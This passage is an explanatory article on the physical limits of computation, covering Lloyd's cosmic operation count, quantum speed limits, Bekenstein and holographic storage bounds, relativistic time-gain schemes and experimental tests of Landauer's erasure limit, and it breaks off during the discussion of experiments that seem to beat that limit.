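# Physical limits on computation in the universe, and the problems they put out of reach

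## What does it mean to count the universe's operations?

Physical limits on computation are the limits that the laws of nature place on every device that processes information, whatever its design. A computer's energy limits how fast it can work, the number of states its matter can take limits how much it can remember, and erasing information makes it give off heat. Physicists derive these limits from a few constants, including the speed of light and Planck's constant (which sets the scale of quantum effects), so they don't need to guess about future technology. All the matter in the observable universe, the region from which light has had time to reach us, can have performed at most about 10^120 (roughly 2^399) elementary operations since the Big Bang 13.8 billion years ago.

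Seth Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002) made this estimate and offered three ways to read it. First, if all the matter in the universe had formed one computer, that computer could have taken no more than 10^120 steps. Second, a quantum computer would need at least 10^120 operations to simulate the whole universe. Third, the universe is itself a computer, and 10^120 is the number of operations it has performed so far. Only the third reading is controversial. In Edge's *The Computational Universe*, Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, recalled receiving "hate mail" from famous scientists over it. Questions about which problems anyone could ever solve depend only on the first reading, so this dispute does not affect them.

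The cosmic figures are order-of-magnitude upper bounds, not forecasts. Lloyd deliberately dropped factors such as 2π. Kurian (2025), in *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe*, repeated the argument and got 10^120 to 10^123, depending on which numerical factors one keeps. Actual computing falls far short of these figures. Lloyd estimated, erring on the high side, that all man-made computers had performed about 10^31 operations in the two years before his paper, and no more than about twice that in all of history. His earlier paper, *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, warned that there is "no guarantee" that anyone will ever reach the limits, however ingenious computer designers become.

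### Elementary operations and floating-point operations

An elementary operation, or op, is one basic step of a computation. Lloyd describes three: NOT flips a bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, AND takes two bits and returns 1 only if both are 1, and FANOUT copies a bit. Combinations of these three can compute any function that turns one string of bits into another. In an electronic computer, an op corresponds to a transistor, a microscopic switch, changing state.

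Manufacturers usually advertise speed in a different unit, the floating-point operation (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic calculation, such as multiplying two numbers stored in a binary version of scientific notation. Sony rated the PlayStation 5's graphics chip at 10.3 trillion FLOPs per second on 32-bit numbers (*Unveiling New Details of PlayStation 5*, PlayStation Blog, 2020). Each of these calculations takes many elementary steps.

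The number of transistor switches in a calculation depends on the circuit. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) analyzed a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. Sixteen AND gates combine each digit of one number with each digit of the other, and twelve small adding circuits sum the results. The circuit needs at least 368 transistors, and roughly a tenth of them switch in any one multiplication. Allowing for control circuitry and other overhead, they estimated 30 to 3,000 switches per 4-bit calculation. The number of gates grows roughly with the square of the number of digits, so a 32-bit calculation would take about 64 times as many switches, or roughly 2,000 to 200,000.

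*A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) uses a more cautious rule when nobody has documented the switching. It counts one operation for each bit of the result, which gives 32 per calculation on a PlayStation 5. Depending on the method, the console at full speed performs about 3 × 10^14 to 2 × 10^18 elementary operations per second.

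A several-thousandfold spread makes casual comparisons unreliable. The 2002 estimate for man-made computers implies a worldwide rate of about 10^23 operations per second. Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, put the rate at 10^20 to 10^22, even though the world's computers had multiplied and sped up for more than two decades. The newer figure is lower because the operations are counted differently. The older figure is based on 100,000 elementary operations per tick of a computer's clock, while the newer one is based on ten to a hundred billion logical operations per second for each processor.

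Estimates for the brain vary in the same way. Lloyd and Reilly get a few trillion operations per second if they count only the information in neurons' firing, and about 10^19 if they count each neurotransmitter molecule that binds at a synapse. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives 10^15 to 10^17 and acknowledges that the literature uses "operations" loosely. Against a total of 10^120, a disagreement of a few thousandfold hardly matters, because it amounts to about 12 doublings out of nearly 400.

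### Bits and powers of two

A bit is one choice between two possibilities. Two bits can form four patterns (00, 01, 10 and 11), three bits can form eight, and n bits can form 2^n. Bits therefore measure the size of a search as well as the size of a memory, because a search over n bits has 2^n candidates.

Powers of ten are easy to convert to powers of two because 2^10 is 1,024, or roughly 10^3. Three factors of ten therefore equal about ten factors of two. Since 10^120 contains forty groups of three factors of ten, it is close to 2^400. This estimate is slightly too high because 1,024 is slightly more than 1,000. Each factor of ten equals about 3.32 factors of two, not 3.33, which gives about 2^399.

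| Quantity | Power of ten | Power of two |
|---|---|---|
| Floating-point operations of a PlayStation 5 in one second | 10^13 | 2^43 |
| Elementary operations of all man-made computers in the two years before the 2002 estimate | 10^31 | 2^103 |
| Bits that all the matter in the universe could register | 10^90 | 2^299 |
| Elementary operations of the universe since the Big Bang | 10^120 | 2^399 |

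Adding one bit to a search doubles the work. If the console could test one candidate with every floating-point operation, which is a very generous assumption, it would get through all 2^68 candidates of a 68-bit search in about eleven months and a 69-bit search in 22. A 78-bit search would take about a thousand times as long as the 68-bit one, or more than 900 years, and a 100-bit search would take nearly four billion years. A machine twice as fast can search one more bit in the same time, and a machine a thousand times as fast can search ten more. The uncertainty about how many switches make up a calculation therefore matters little, because a factor of 6,000 is fewer than thirteen doublings out of 399.

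### Separate budgets for speed, memory and heat

Physics limits a computer in more than one way, and a design that stays within one limit may still break another. One limit is on speed. A theorem of Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin shows that the maximum number of operations a system can perform per second is proportional to its energy, and the figure of 10^120 comes from this limit. The energy must be present during the operation, but the computer need not use it up.

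A system's memory capacity depends on its entropy, which is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states it can be in. Three coins can show eight combinations of heads and tails, and the base-2 logarithm of eight is three, so the coins can store three bits. A fourth coin doubles the number of combinations and adds one bit. The logarithm is useful because when two systems combine, their numbers of states multiply while their storage capacities add.

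A box of gas works like the coins but has vastly more states. Quantum mechanics allows it only a finite number of distinguishable states for a given energy and volume. Its entropy is S = k ln W, where W is the number of states and k is Boltzmann's constant, and dividing S by k ln 2 converts it to bits. The states have to be distinguishable because two messages stored in states that no measurement could tell apart would be one message. Lloyd points out that the relevant entropy is the largest the matter could have, which measures how much information it could store. A computer in the middle of a calculation is in one definite state, so its actual entropy is zero.

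The third budget is heat. By Landauer's principle, erasing a bit releases a minimum amount of heat proportional to the temperature of the surroundings. The speed budget depends on the energy a machine holds and the heat budget on the energy it gives off, so the two can give very different limits for the same machine. Gurses notes that Lloyd's bound applies to the reversible steps a given mass can take, whereas Gurses's own count is of the irreversible operations a given power supply can sustain. Beenakker (2007), in *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation*, lists the speed of light as a further constraint, because it limits how quickly one part of a computer can send information to another.

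### Classical and quantum computers

A classical computer's bits are in one definite pattern at any moment, but a quantum computer's n quantum bits, or qubits, can be in a superposition, a combination in which each of the 2^n possible patterns has its own numerical weight. A single operation can change all the weights at once, but reading the qubits yields only one pattern. A quantum algorithm therefore has to make the weights of the wrong answers cancel out before the computer reads the qubits, and researchers know how to do this with an exponential speedup only for problems with a suitable structure.

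A quantum computer is bound by Lloyd's total like any other machine, because that total counts quantum operations and the computer uses one each time it takes a step. Its advantage is that it can solve some problems in far fewer steps. *Probing the Planck scale with quantum computation* (Katz and Kotler, 2026) equates a machine of n logical qubits (qubits protected by error correction) with at least 2^n classical operations, which exceeds 2^399 for a few hundred qubits. But Katz and Kotler note that a classical computer does not have to imitate the quantum one and may have a faster method. Classical methods for factoring large numbers, for example, take far fewer than 2^n steps.

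### Uncomputable, out of reach, or expensive

"Impossible to compute" can mean several things. The strongest meaning is that the problem is uncomputable, so no program solves it even with unlimited time and memory. Alan Turing found the standard example in the 1930s. He showed that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that reads the text of any program, uses the first to check whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite. Given its own text, the second program would stop exactly when it runs forever, which is a contradiction. So the first program cannot exist, however much energy is available.

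Turing's result concerns programs with unlimited memory. If a machine has a fixed memory of n bits and no outside input, it is possible in principle to determine whether it will halt. The memory has only 2^n patterns, so a machine that has run for more than 2^n steps must have repeated one and will loop forever.

A computation can be possible in principle and still need more operations than the universe could have performed. For example, a program could count through every setting of 64 bytes of memory, about enough for one line of text, and then stop. It is easy to prove that the program stops, but 64 bytes are 512 bits, so the count takes 2^512 steps, or about 10^154. That is about 10^34 times more than the universe could have performed in its whole history. No cleverer method can shorten the count, because the task is to pass through every setting. Most problems are not like this, and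 a long search is often due more to the method than to the problem. Beenakker would class anything the universe could not compute within its own age as metaphysics rather than physics.

Other problems are only expensive today. El Capitan, the supercomputer that led the TOP500 ranking through 2025, performs 1.81 × 10^18 floating-point operations per second on 29.7 megawatts, according to Gurses. If it could test one candidate per operation, a search over 90 bits would take about 22 years and use about 5.6 terawatt-hours of electricity, which costs roughly $560 million at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. A government could buy 22 such machines and finish the search within a year.

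## How fast can matter compute, and how much can it store?

In 1962 the mathematician Hans Bremermann conjectured that no data-processing system, artificial or living, can process more than about 2 × 10^47 bits per second for each gram of its mass. That figure is mc²/h rounded up, where m is the mass, c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. Without rounding, the limit for one kilogram is 1.36 × 10^50 bits per second.

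Bremermann reasoned that a machine has to represent information physically and then measure it. If it uses energy levels to do this, a machine of mass m has at most E = mc² of energy to spread over them. Bremermann took Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to mean that a measurement lasting a time Δt cannot separate energies closer together than h/Δt. Dividing the total energy by this smallest step gives mc²Δt/h bits in the time Δt, or mc²/h bits per second. Adding channels does not raise this limit, because they all share the same energy. Bremermann concluded that faster computers would never be enough to solve problems with vast numbers of possibilities, now called transcomputational problems.

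The step about measurement is wrong, because Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm showed in the 1960s that an energy measurement can be both quick and precise. The uncertainty principle instead limits how fast a system can change. A system whose energy has a spread of ΔE needs at least a time πħ/(2ΔE), where ħ is h/2π, to reach an orthogonal state, meaning one that a measurement can always tell apart from the original. A bit's 0 and 1 are orthogonal states, so this also limits how fast a bit can flip.

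### The Margolus–Levitin theorem

A system can have a low average energy and still have an enormous energy spread, if it has a small chance of a very high energy. The limit based on spread would let such a system change almost instantly. In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, Margolus and Levitin proved that a system with average energy E above its ground state (its lowest possible energy) needs a time of at least πħ/2E to reach an orthogonal state, however large the spread. One joule therefore allows at most about 6 × 10^33 flips per second.

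The proof treats a quantum state as a combination of parts, each with a definite energy. Each part behaves like an arrow that turns at a steady rate proportional to its energy. The arrows all start out pointing the same way, and the state becomes orthogonal to the original when the arrows, weighted by their shares of the state, cancel out. Low-energy arrows turn slowly, so a state with little energy cannot become orthogonal quickly.

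To turn this into an exact limit, Margolus and Levitin used an inequality that holds for every angle x of zero or more:

cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x)

Here x is the angle through which an arrow has turned, which is its energy times t/ħ. The cosine measures how far the arrow still points in the original direction, and the sine measures how far it points sideways. When the arrows cancel out, the average cosine and the average sine over all of them are both zero. The average of x is Et/ħ, so averaging the inequality over all the arrows gives 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ, which rearranges to t ≥ πħ/2E.

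A system with two parts reaches the limit if the parts have equal weights and energies of 0 and 2E, which makes the average energy E. The zero-energy arrow stays still while the other one turns. After half a turn, which takes exactly πħ/2E, the arrows point in opposite directions and cancel out. After another half turn the system is back where it started.

A proton's spin, for example, can point up or down, which stores one bit, and a magnetic field at right angles to it makes it flip back and forth. In a field of 10 tesla, which a strong laboratory magnet can produce, the proton's average energy is about 1.4 × 10^-25 joules above its minimum, and a flip takes about 1.2 nanoseconds. Doubling the field doubles the energy and halves the time. According to Lloyd, some experimental quantum computers were flipping bits at this limit in 2000.

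Most systems run slower than the Margolus-Levitin limit. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies every system that reaches it exactly. A system cannot reach it if random noise leaves the system with some probability of being in each of its possible states. Margolus and Levitin also showed that a system stepping through a long series of different states can run only half as fast as one going back and forth between two. Lloyd used the faster rate because a single logic gate only has to flip a bit. The factor of two does not matter for estimates of this kind.

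Splitting the energy among many gates does not raise the total rate either. One gate with a joule of energy can perform up to 6 × 10^33 operations per second. If a thousand gates share the joule equally, each has a thousandth of the energy and runs a thousand times more slowly, so together they perform the same number. In general, N gates that share an energy E equally can each perform at most 2E/(πħN) operations per second. The N cancels when their rates are added, so the maximum total rate depends only on the energy.

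### One kilogram in one liter

In 2000 Lloyd used the theorem to calculate the limits of an "ultimate laptop", a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one liter. Its energy is mc², or 9 × 10^16 joules. Multiplying this by 2/πħ gives 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, exactly four times Bremermann's figure. At that speed, the laptop would take 2 × 10^-20 seconds to perform the 10^31 operations that all man-made computers performed in the two years before the 2002 estimate.

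Lloyd's figure assumes that the computer can convert its whole mass into usable energy. In ordinary matter, nearly all of the energy is in the mass of the protons and neutrons, where it doesn't contribute to computation. Margolus and Levitin noted that a system's energy should be measured from the lowest level it can reach. If the protons and neutrons can't turn into radiation, their mass is part of that lowest level and adds nothing to the speed.

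Lloyd also estimated how much a kilogram of matter could compute and store if it stayed in the form of atoms. It contains about 10^25 nuclei, and each could store one bit. The electrical and magnetic forces between nuclei and electrons would allow about 10^15 operations per bit per second, for a total of about 10^40 operations per second. That is roughly 50 billion times less than the maximum.

To estimate the memory of the ultimate laptop, Lloyd treated the converted kilogram as a box of light in thermal equilibrium, because the formulas for this case are well known. Light with 9 × 10^16 joules of energy in a one-liter box has a temperature of 587 million kelvins. Its entropy is 4E/3T, where E is the energy and T is the temperature, or 2.04 × 10^8 joules per kelvin. Dividing by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, gives 2.13 × 10^31 bits.

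The real maximum is slightly higher, since other light particles such as neutrinos would also store information. At a fixed energy and volume, memory grows only with the fourth root of the number of particle types, so 10,000 times as many types would store ten times as much.

At this temperature the computer is a plasma about 40 times as hot as the center of the Sun. Lloyd and Ng pointed out in *Black Hole Computers* (2004) that a kilogram of matter converted completely to energy is in effect a 20-megaton hydrogen bomb. To use it as a computer, engineers would have to control how its particles interact as it exploded.

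Each bit could flip about 2.5 × 10^19 times per second. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross the ten-centimeter computer, and in that time each bit flips about eight billion times. The machine therefore has to work as a huge number of nearly independent processors, which suits problems that split into separate pieces. A calculation in which each step depends on the previous one would leave most of the machine idle.

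Getting data in and out is even harder, because the computer works throughout its volume but information can enter and leave only through its surface. Lloyd calculated that a surface at the temperature of the memory could radiate at most 7 × 10^42 bits per square meter per second, so a surface of 0.01 square meters could radiate about 7 × 10^40 bits per second. The computer performs more than seven billion operations for every bit that leaves, so nearly all of its work would have to be on data already inside.

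Correcting an error means removing the wrong bit from the computer, and that bit has to leave through the same surface. The computer would overheat unless it made fewer than about one error in ten billion operations. Even at that rate, about 4 × 10^26 watts would pass through the machine, roughly the power output of the Sun and enough to replace the machine's entire energy in less than a nanosecond. Lloyd concluded that a reliable machine would have to run more slowly than the maximum.

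A cooler computer has a milder version of the same problem. A machine that stored 10^23 bits, one on each of 10^23 atoms, and read them one after another at 10^12 bits per second would take about 3,000 years to go through its memory once. To use that much memory, it would need a very large number of connections working in parallel.

### Compressing the computer into a black hole

A computer of a given mass has the same maximum speed at any size, because the speed depends only on its energy. Compression changes how much it can store and how quickly its parts can communicate. A kilogram of matter becomes a black hole when compressed to a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 meters, about a trillionth of a proton's radius. No known technology could compress matter this far.

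The entropy of a black hole is proportional to the area of its event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can return. A one-kilogram black hole has an entropy of 3.8 × 10^16 bits, or nearly five petabytes. The same mass could store 500 trillion times as much if it filled a liter.

| One kilogram as | Operations per second | Bits | Operations per bit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms, with one bit per nucleus | 10^40 | 10^25 | 10^15 |
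| Radiation in one liter | 5.4 × 10^50 | 2.1 × 10^31 | 2.5 × 10^19 |
| A black hole | 5.4 × 10^50 | 3.8 × 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^34 |

So few bits share the energy that each can flip every 7 × 10^-35 seconds. Light takes about 1.6 × 10^-35 seconds to travel halfway around the horizon, so every bit can affect every other bit in the time of one flip. The black hole therefore works as one very fast serial processor.

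A black hole computer would not work for long. Stephen Hawking showed that black holes give off radiation and shrink, and small ones shrink fastest. Lloyd estimated that a one-kilogram black hole would last about 10^-19 seconds, enough time for 10^32 operations. Lloyd and Ng later gave a lifetime of 10^-21 seconds, enough for about 5 × 10^29.

To compute with a black hole, a user would enter data by choosing what matter to drop in, and the answer would have to come out in the Hawking radiation. In Hawking's original analysis, this radiation was random and carried no information about what had fallen in. By 2004 most physicists, including Hawking, had come to think it does carry the information, in scrambled form. But nobody has a complete theory of quantum gravity, so nobody knows whether a black hole could run a chosen program.

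### The Bekenstein and holographic bounds

Black holes also determine how much information any object can hold. Jacob Bekenstein imagined slowly lowering an object into a black hole. The object's entropy disappears from the outside world, while the black hole gains entropy because its horizon grows. If the object had more entropy than the black hole gained, the total would fall, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics. So the object's entropy must have a maximum, and this depends only on its energy E and on the radius R of the smallest sphere that encloses it:

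number of bits ≤ 2πER/(ħc ln 2)

The Bekenstein bound for one kilogram in a one-liter sphere is about 1.6 × 10^42 bits. The hot radiation in Lloyd's computer stores roughly a hundred billion times less. A black hole reaches the bound exactly. At one kilogram, its radius is 1.5 × 10^-27 meters, which gives the 3.8 × 10^16 bits listed in the table.

The holographic bound follows from the Bekenstein bound. Gravity limits the energy that fits inside a sphere, because a sphere of radius R that contains more than Rc⁴/2G (where G is the gravitational constant) collapses into a larger black hole. Putting this maximum energy into Bekenstein's formula gives a limit that depends only on the sphere's surface area A:

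number of bits ≤ Ac³/(4Għ ln 2)

This is about 1.4 × 10^69 bits per square meter. A one-liter sphere could hold up to 7 × 10^67 bits, but only as a black hole with seven times the mass of the Earth. The storage limit for one kilogram is therefore far lower than the limit for one liter.

The holographic bound also rules out hypothetical computers that calculate with unlimited-precision numbers, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*. In 1979 Arnold Schönhage showed that such a machine could solve extremely hard problems in few steps by packing an exponentially long calculation into the digits of a single number. But a number with unlimited digits holds unlimited information, which no region of finite size can store.

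### Does every operation need a distinguishable state?

The Margolus–Levitin theorem limits how often a system can reach an orthogonal state. To derive a limit on computing from this, Lloyd had to assume that each logical operation takes the computer to a new orthogonal state. Stephen Jordan's *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (2017) showed that a quantum computer can violate this assumption while still obeying the theorem.

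Jordan started from a design by the physicist Richard Feynman. One part of the computer holds the data, and the other is a clock, a row of qubits in which the position of a single 1 marks how many gates have acted. When the 1 hops forward one place, the next gate acts on the data, and when it hops back, the last gate is undone. Because the system is quantum, the 1 can be spread over many places at once, and it then travels along the row like a wave.

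For a program of G gates, Jordan made the wave about G places wide and added G gates that do nothing at each end of the program. The wave begins in the first idle stretch, before any real gate has acted, and ends in the last, after all of them have. Because the wave is so wide, moving it by one place barely changes it, so a single gate takes the computer only a tiny part of the way to an orthogonal state. The whole program passes through only about three orthogonal states, at the beginning, middle and end, however many gates it has.

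A wide, smooth wave also has very little energy. Making the program ten times longer cuts the energy by a factor of 100 but the gates per second by only a factor of ten, so the gates per second per unit of energy grow in proportion to the program's length, without limit. Jordan also allowed for the wave spreading as it moves. With 2G idle gates at each end, the probability of measuring the completed result is at least 88%.

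The gates act in the right order even though the timing of each gate is very uncertain, because the 1 can only hop to a neighboring place. The uncertainty shifts all the gates together.

Jordan's designs do not show that computers can be arbitrarily fast. If the forces between qubits have a fixed strength, the first design slows down as programs get longer, and the second runs at a constant speed. With these designs, speed can grow without limit at a fixed energy only if the forces grow with the length of the program. Jordan left open whether another design could avoid this. If none can, a limit on the strength of the forces would also limit speed. It was also unknown whether a machine with so little energy could withstand noise.

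The clock also takes up memory. In the basic design, it needs about one qubit per gate, so a program of 10^50 gates would need about 10^50 clock qubits, far more than a kilogram of matter can store. A computer could run the program in shorter blocks, so the memory limit makes Jordan's method less powerful but does not rule it out. Jordan also found a more compact clock, but it requires more qubits to interact at the same time.

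Jordan suggested another limit on speed, one that does not depend on energy. Two qubits cannot interact faster than a signal can pass between them, so if there is a maximum density of qubits, there is a minimum distance between them and a minimum time for each gate. In a kilogram of atoms filling one liter, with one qubit on each of its 10^25 nuclei, the nuclei are about 5 × 10^-10 meters apart, which light crosses in 1.5 × 10^-18 seconds. If every qubit is always in a two-qubit gate, the total is at most about 3 × 10^42 gates per second. This is about 300 times Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter, but still far below 5.4 × 10^50.

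The same method is less reliable for black holes. Jordan warned against using the holographic bound to calculate a maximum density of qubits and, from that, a maximum computing speed, because concepts such as "nearby" may not have their usual meaning when quantum gravity matters.

Jordan's result does not affect ordinary computers, because each of their gates puts the machine into a state orthogonal to the previous one, so the energy limit applies directly. For quantum computers in general, 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second is a reasonable estimate but not a proven maximum.

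### Gaining time from relativity

A person could wait less for a computation, without a faster computer, by traveling at nearly the speed of light. According to Einstein's theory of relativity, less time passes for such a traveler than for people who stay at home, so the traveler could start a long computation on Earth, fly away and return to find it finished. The computer still has to perform every operation, so its energy and lifetime limit the total number of operations as before.

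Aaronson showed that the trip takes too much energy. For the computer to run 2^100 times as long as the trip seems to take to the traveler, each kilogram of the spaceship needs 2^100 times its own rest energy. This is about 10^47 joules, the energy released by converting more than half of the Sun's mass. The fuel tank would be so large that energy from its far end would take an extremely long time to arrive. Hovering very close to a black hole, where time also passes slowly, has the same drawback because getting away takes just as much energy.

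Other proposals involve computers that take infinitely many steps. If the first step of a computation took half a second, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on, the computer would finish infinitely many steps in one second. It could then solve Turing's halting problem by running any program through all these steps and seeing whether it stopped. But by the 144th step, each step would be shorter than the Planck time, about 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds. Most physicists think shorter times are meaningless.

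General relativity seems to offer another way to gain computing time. It allows Malament–Hogarth spacetimes, in which a computer can run forever while an observer sees the result after a finite time. *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (Borsten and Kim, 2026) examines several of these schemes, along with ordinary space travel, and concludes that quantum effects limit how much time anyone can gain.

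The time advantage α is the computer's running time divided by the observer's waiting time. If a computer runs for 1,000 years while an observer waits for ten, α is 100. In ordinary flat spacetime, the best strategy is for the observer to accelerate at a constant rate while the computer drifts freely. Seen from the computer, the observer leaves at high speed, slows down, turns around and comes back.

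Acceleration has a cost, however. Quantum theory predicts that an accelerating observer detects heat in space that would otherwise seem empty, which is known as the Unruh effect. The temperature T is proportional to the acceleration. An observer who can survive temperatures only up to T therefore has a maximum acceleration, and this gives a maximum time advantage after a waiting time τ:

ln α ≤ πkTτ/ħ

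The advantage can grow at most exponentially, at a maximum rate of πkT/ħ. At an acceleration equal to Earth's gravity, a ten-year trip gives the computer about 17 times as much time as the observer, while the upper limit is a factor of about 175.

This bound rules out an infinite gain, but in practice it is extremely loose. An observer who could survive Unruh radiation at room temperature could in principle multiply the advantage by e (about 2.7) some 10^14 times per second, but only by accelerating at nearly 10^22 times Earth's gravity. A real traveler would run out of fuel long before the Unruh effect mattered.

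Borsten and Kim found that other arrangements give no more than this in the long run:

- **Circling the computer.** An observer who moves in a circle gets a fixed advantage that does not grow exponentially with time.
- **A closed universe.** If space curved back on itself, the observer could go around it and return without accelerating, so there would be no Unruh heat. But the vacuum in a closed space has an energy of its own, and the faster the observer moves, the harder this energy hits.
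- **Anti-de Sitter space.** In this theoretical spacetime, which is not the one we live in, the computer could run forever in warm surroundings. Sooner or later a particle with enough energy to destroy it would come along.

Rotating black holes are the hardest case for limits on computation. According to general relativity alone, an observer who falls in can see the whole infinite future of the outside world before reaching an inner horizon, so a computer left outside could run forever and send the observer its result. But the black hole would evaporate unless its surroundings were hot enough to prevent it, and that heat would eventually destroy the computer.

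Even so, one fall could gain time faster than the bound allows. To keep doing so, the observer would have to cross the inner horizon and find another black hole. Borsten and Kim argued that this is impossible because, under a proposed principle of quantum gravity, the observer would burn up at the inner horizon. Their bound is therefore an average over a long time, and in this case it depends on unproven ideas about quantum gravity. It also applies only to observers with bodies, since someone whose mind could be sent as a light signal would experience no time on the way.

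Borsten and Kim pointed out that the Bekenstein bound has the same form as the limit on time advantage. The logarithm of the number of memory states, divided by the computer's diameter, is at most proportional to its energy, just as the logarithm of the time advantage, divided by the waiting time, is at most proportional to the energy that the observer and computer can withstand. They also looked for ways around the memory limit. If nature had a huge number of particle types, a gas of them could store more than the Bekenstein bound allows. A conjecture in quantum gravity would prevent this by limiting the number of types, but it is also unproven.

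Time travel would make all of these limits on speed much less important. Some solutions of Einstein's equations contain closed timelike curves, which are paths that lead back into their own past. A computer using such a curve could receive a possible answer from its own future and test it. It would send a right answer back unchanged, but replace a wrong one with the next candidate. A wrong answer could not consistently arrive, because the computer would send back a different one. If a right answer exists, it is the only one that can consistently arrive, so the computer finds it with a single test. Nobody has found a closed timelike curve in nature. Aaronson included time travel among the exotic proposals and doubted that any of them would make hard searches easy.

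## Must every operation cost energy?

In 1961, Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat when it discards information, an idea now called Landauer's principle. Operations that discard no information have no such minimum.

### Why erasing a bit gives off heat

A particle in one of two hollows, with a hill between them, can serve as a memory. The left hollow represents 0 and the right one represents 1. To reset the memory to 0, a machine must bring the particle to the left hollow, whichever side it started on.

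In an isolated system, two different starting states never lead to the same final state, so someone who knew every detail of the final state could in principle work backward to the start. After a bit is erased, the difference between a former 0 and a former 1 must therefore survive in the motion of the molecules around the memory. Nobody can read it there, but it doubles the number of states the surroundings could be in.

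Since entropy is k ln W, doubling the number of states W adds k ln 2 to the entropy of the surroundings. Heat Q that flows into surroundings at temperature T adds an entropy of Q/T. The heat has to account for at least the extra entropy, which gives Landauer's limit:

Q ≥ kT ln 2

Erasing a bit at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, this is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits, or 43 exabytes. At 2.7 kelvins, the temperature of the microwave radiation that fills space, the minimum is 2.6 × 10^-23 joules. *Landauer erasure and horizon information in an expanding universe* (2026) extends the formula to the temperature of the cosmic horizon. Refrigerating a computer does not get around the limit. Gurses points out that if a computer erases a bit in the cold and a heat pump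 moves the heat to warmer surroundings, the total energy needed is still at least kT ln 2 at the warmer temperature.

According to Bennett's *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2002), the limit applies not only when a computer resets memory but also when two paths through a program merge and the computer keeps no record of which one it took.

Resetting a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 dissipates at least kT ln 2 of energy. If the bit is 0 with 99% probability, its entropy is only 0.08 bits, and resetting it can dissipate as little as 8% of that amount. A machine with a record of the bit's value can reset it without dissipating any energy, but it will have to erase the record sooner or later.

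This last point resolved an old puzzle. In the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell imagined a demon that opens and closes a tiny door between two chambers of gas, letting fast molecules collect on one side and slow ones on the other. The demon would create a temperature difference without doing any work, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics. Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's at IBM, and, independently, Oliver Penrose showed that the demon can measure the molecules without giving off heat but must eventually clear its memory. Clearing it releases enough heat to preserve the second law.

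### Experimental tests

Landauer's limit went untested for half a century because the heat involved is so small. Antoine Bérut and colleagues in Lyon made the first test in 2012, and *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes it in full. The memory was a silica bead, two micrometers across, in water. A laser beam jumped between two spots 10,000 times per second, creating two traps that could each hold the bead.

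To erase the bit, the group dimmed the laser until the hill between the hollows was only 2.2 kT high, low enough for random collisions with water molecules to carry the bead across. They then moved the water so that its drag pushed the bead toward the 0 side, and raised the hill again. They repeated this a few hundred times at each speed and calculated the heat from the bead's path and the drag force. Slower erasures released less heat, and the excess over the limit shrank in proportion to 1/τ, where τ is the duration. Extrapolating the fit to an infinitely slow erasure gave 0.72 kT, close to the theoretical limit of kT ln 2, or 0.693 kT.

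Some individual runs released less heat than Landauer's limit, and a few absorbed heat, because random collisions pushed the bead the right way. The limit applies only to the average over many runs.

A weakness of this test was that the erasure sometimes failed, and the limit is lower for unreliable erasure. With 80% success it is about 0.19 kT. The group counted only the runs in which the bead ended up on the correct side, which were at least 95% of the runs in the data used for the fit.

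Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, avoided this problem. A camera tracked a 200-nanometer particle, and a computer applied electric forces that imitated two hollows separated by a hill 13 kT high. Every erasure succeeded, and the work for very slow erasure came to 0.71 ± 0.03 kT. In a control, they lowered and raised the hill in the same way but did not push the particle toward either side. The particle ended up left or right at random, so the number of possible states stayed at two, and the work was only 0.05 kT. The control is the best evidence that the heat comes from losing information and not from moving the particle.

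Magnetic memory, which computers use, gave a less precise result. Hong, Lambson and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits*, used magnetic fields to reset thousands of magnets, each less than 100 nanometers wide. They measured 1.45 ± 0.35 kT per bit in one set of runs and 1.0 ± 0.22 kT in another. They attributed the excess over Landauer's limit mainly to magnets that were slightly misaligned with the fields. These figures exclude the energy used to produce the fields.

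In *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026) stored a bit in the position of a tiny vibrating beam and used machine learning to find efficient ways to erase it. Slow erasures required kT ln 2 of work plus an overhead proportional to 1/τ, as with the bead. An erasure lasting ten vibrations, or about nine milliseconds, needed roughly 1.1 kT of work. An erasure shorter than about two vibrations is too brief for the beam to pass its heat to the air, so the beam warms up. Even an ideal erasure this fast needs kT of work instead of 0.69 kT.

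Two experiments seemed to beat the limit. The first, described in *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath* (Dago and Bellon, 2026), used a similar beam, with an electronic controller that switched the force whenever the beam crossed the middle. When the controller was set to switch slightly late, each crossing took energy out of the beam and cooled it, and erasing a bit took only 0.54 kT of work, 78% of the limit. The controller was acting as a Maxwell's demon. To switch late, it had to remember which side the beam came from, and the measured work did not include the energy needed to erase that memory. Dago and Bellon concluded that Landauer's principle still holds.

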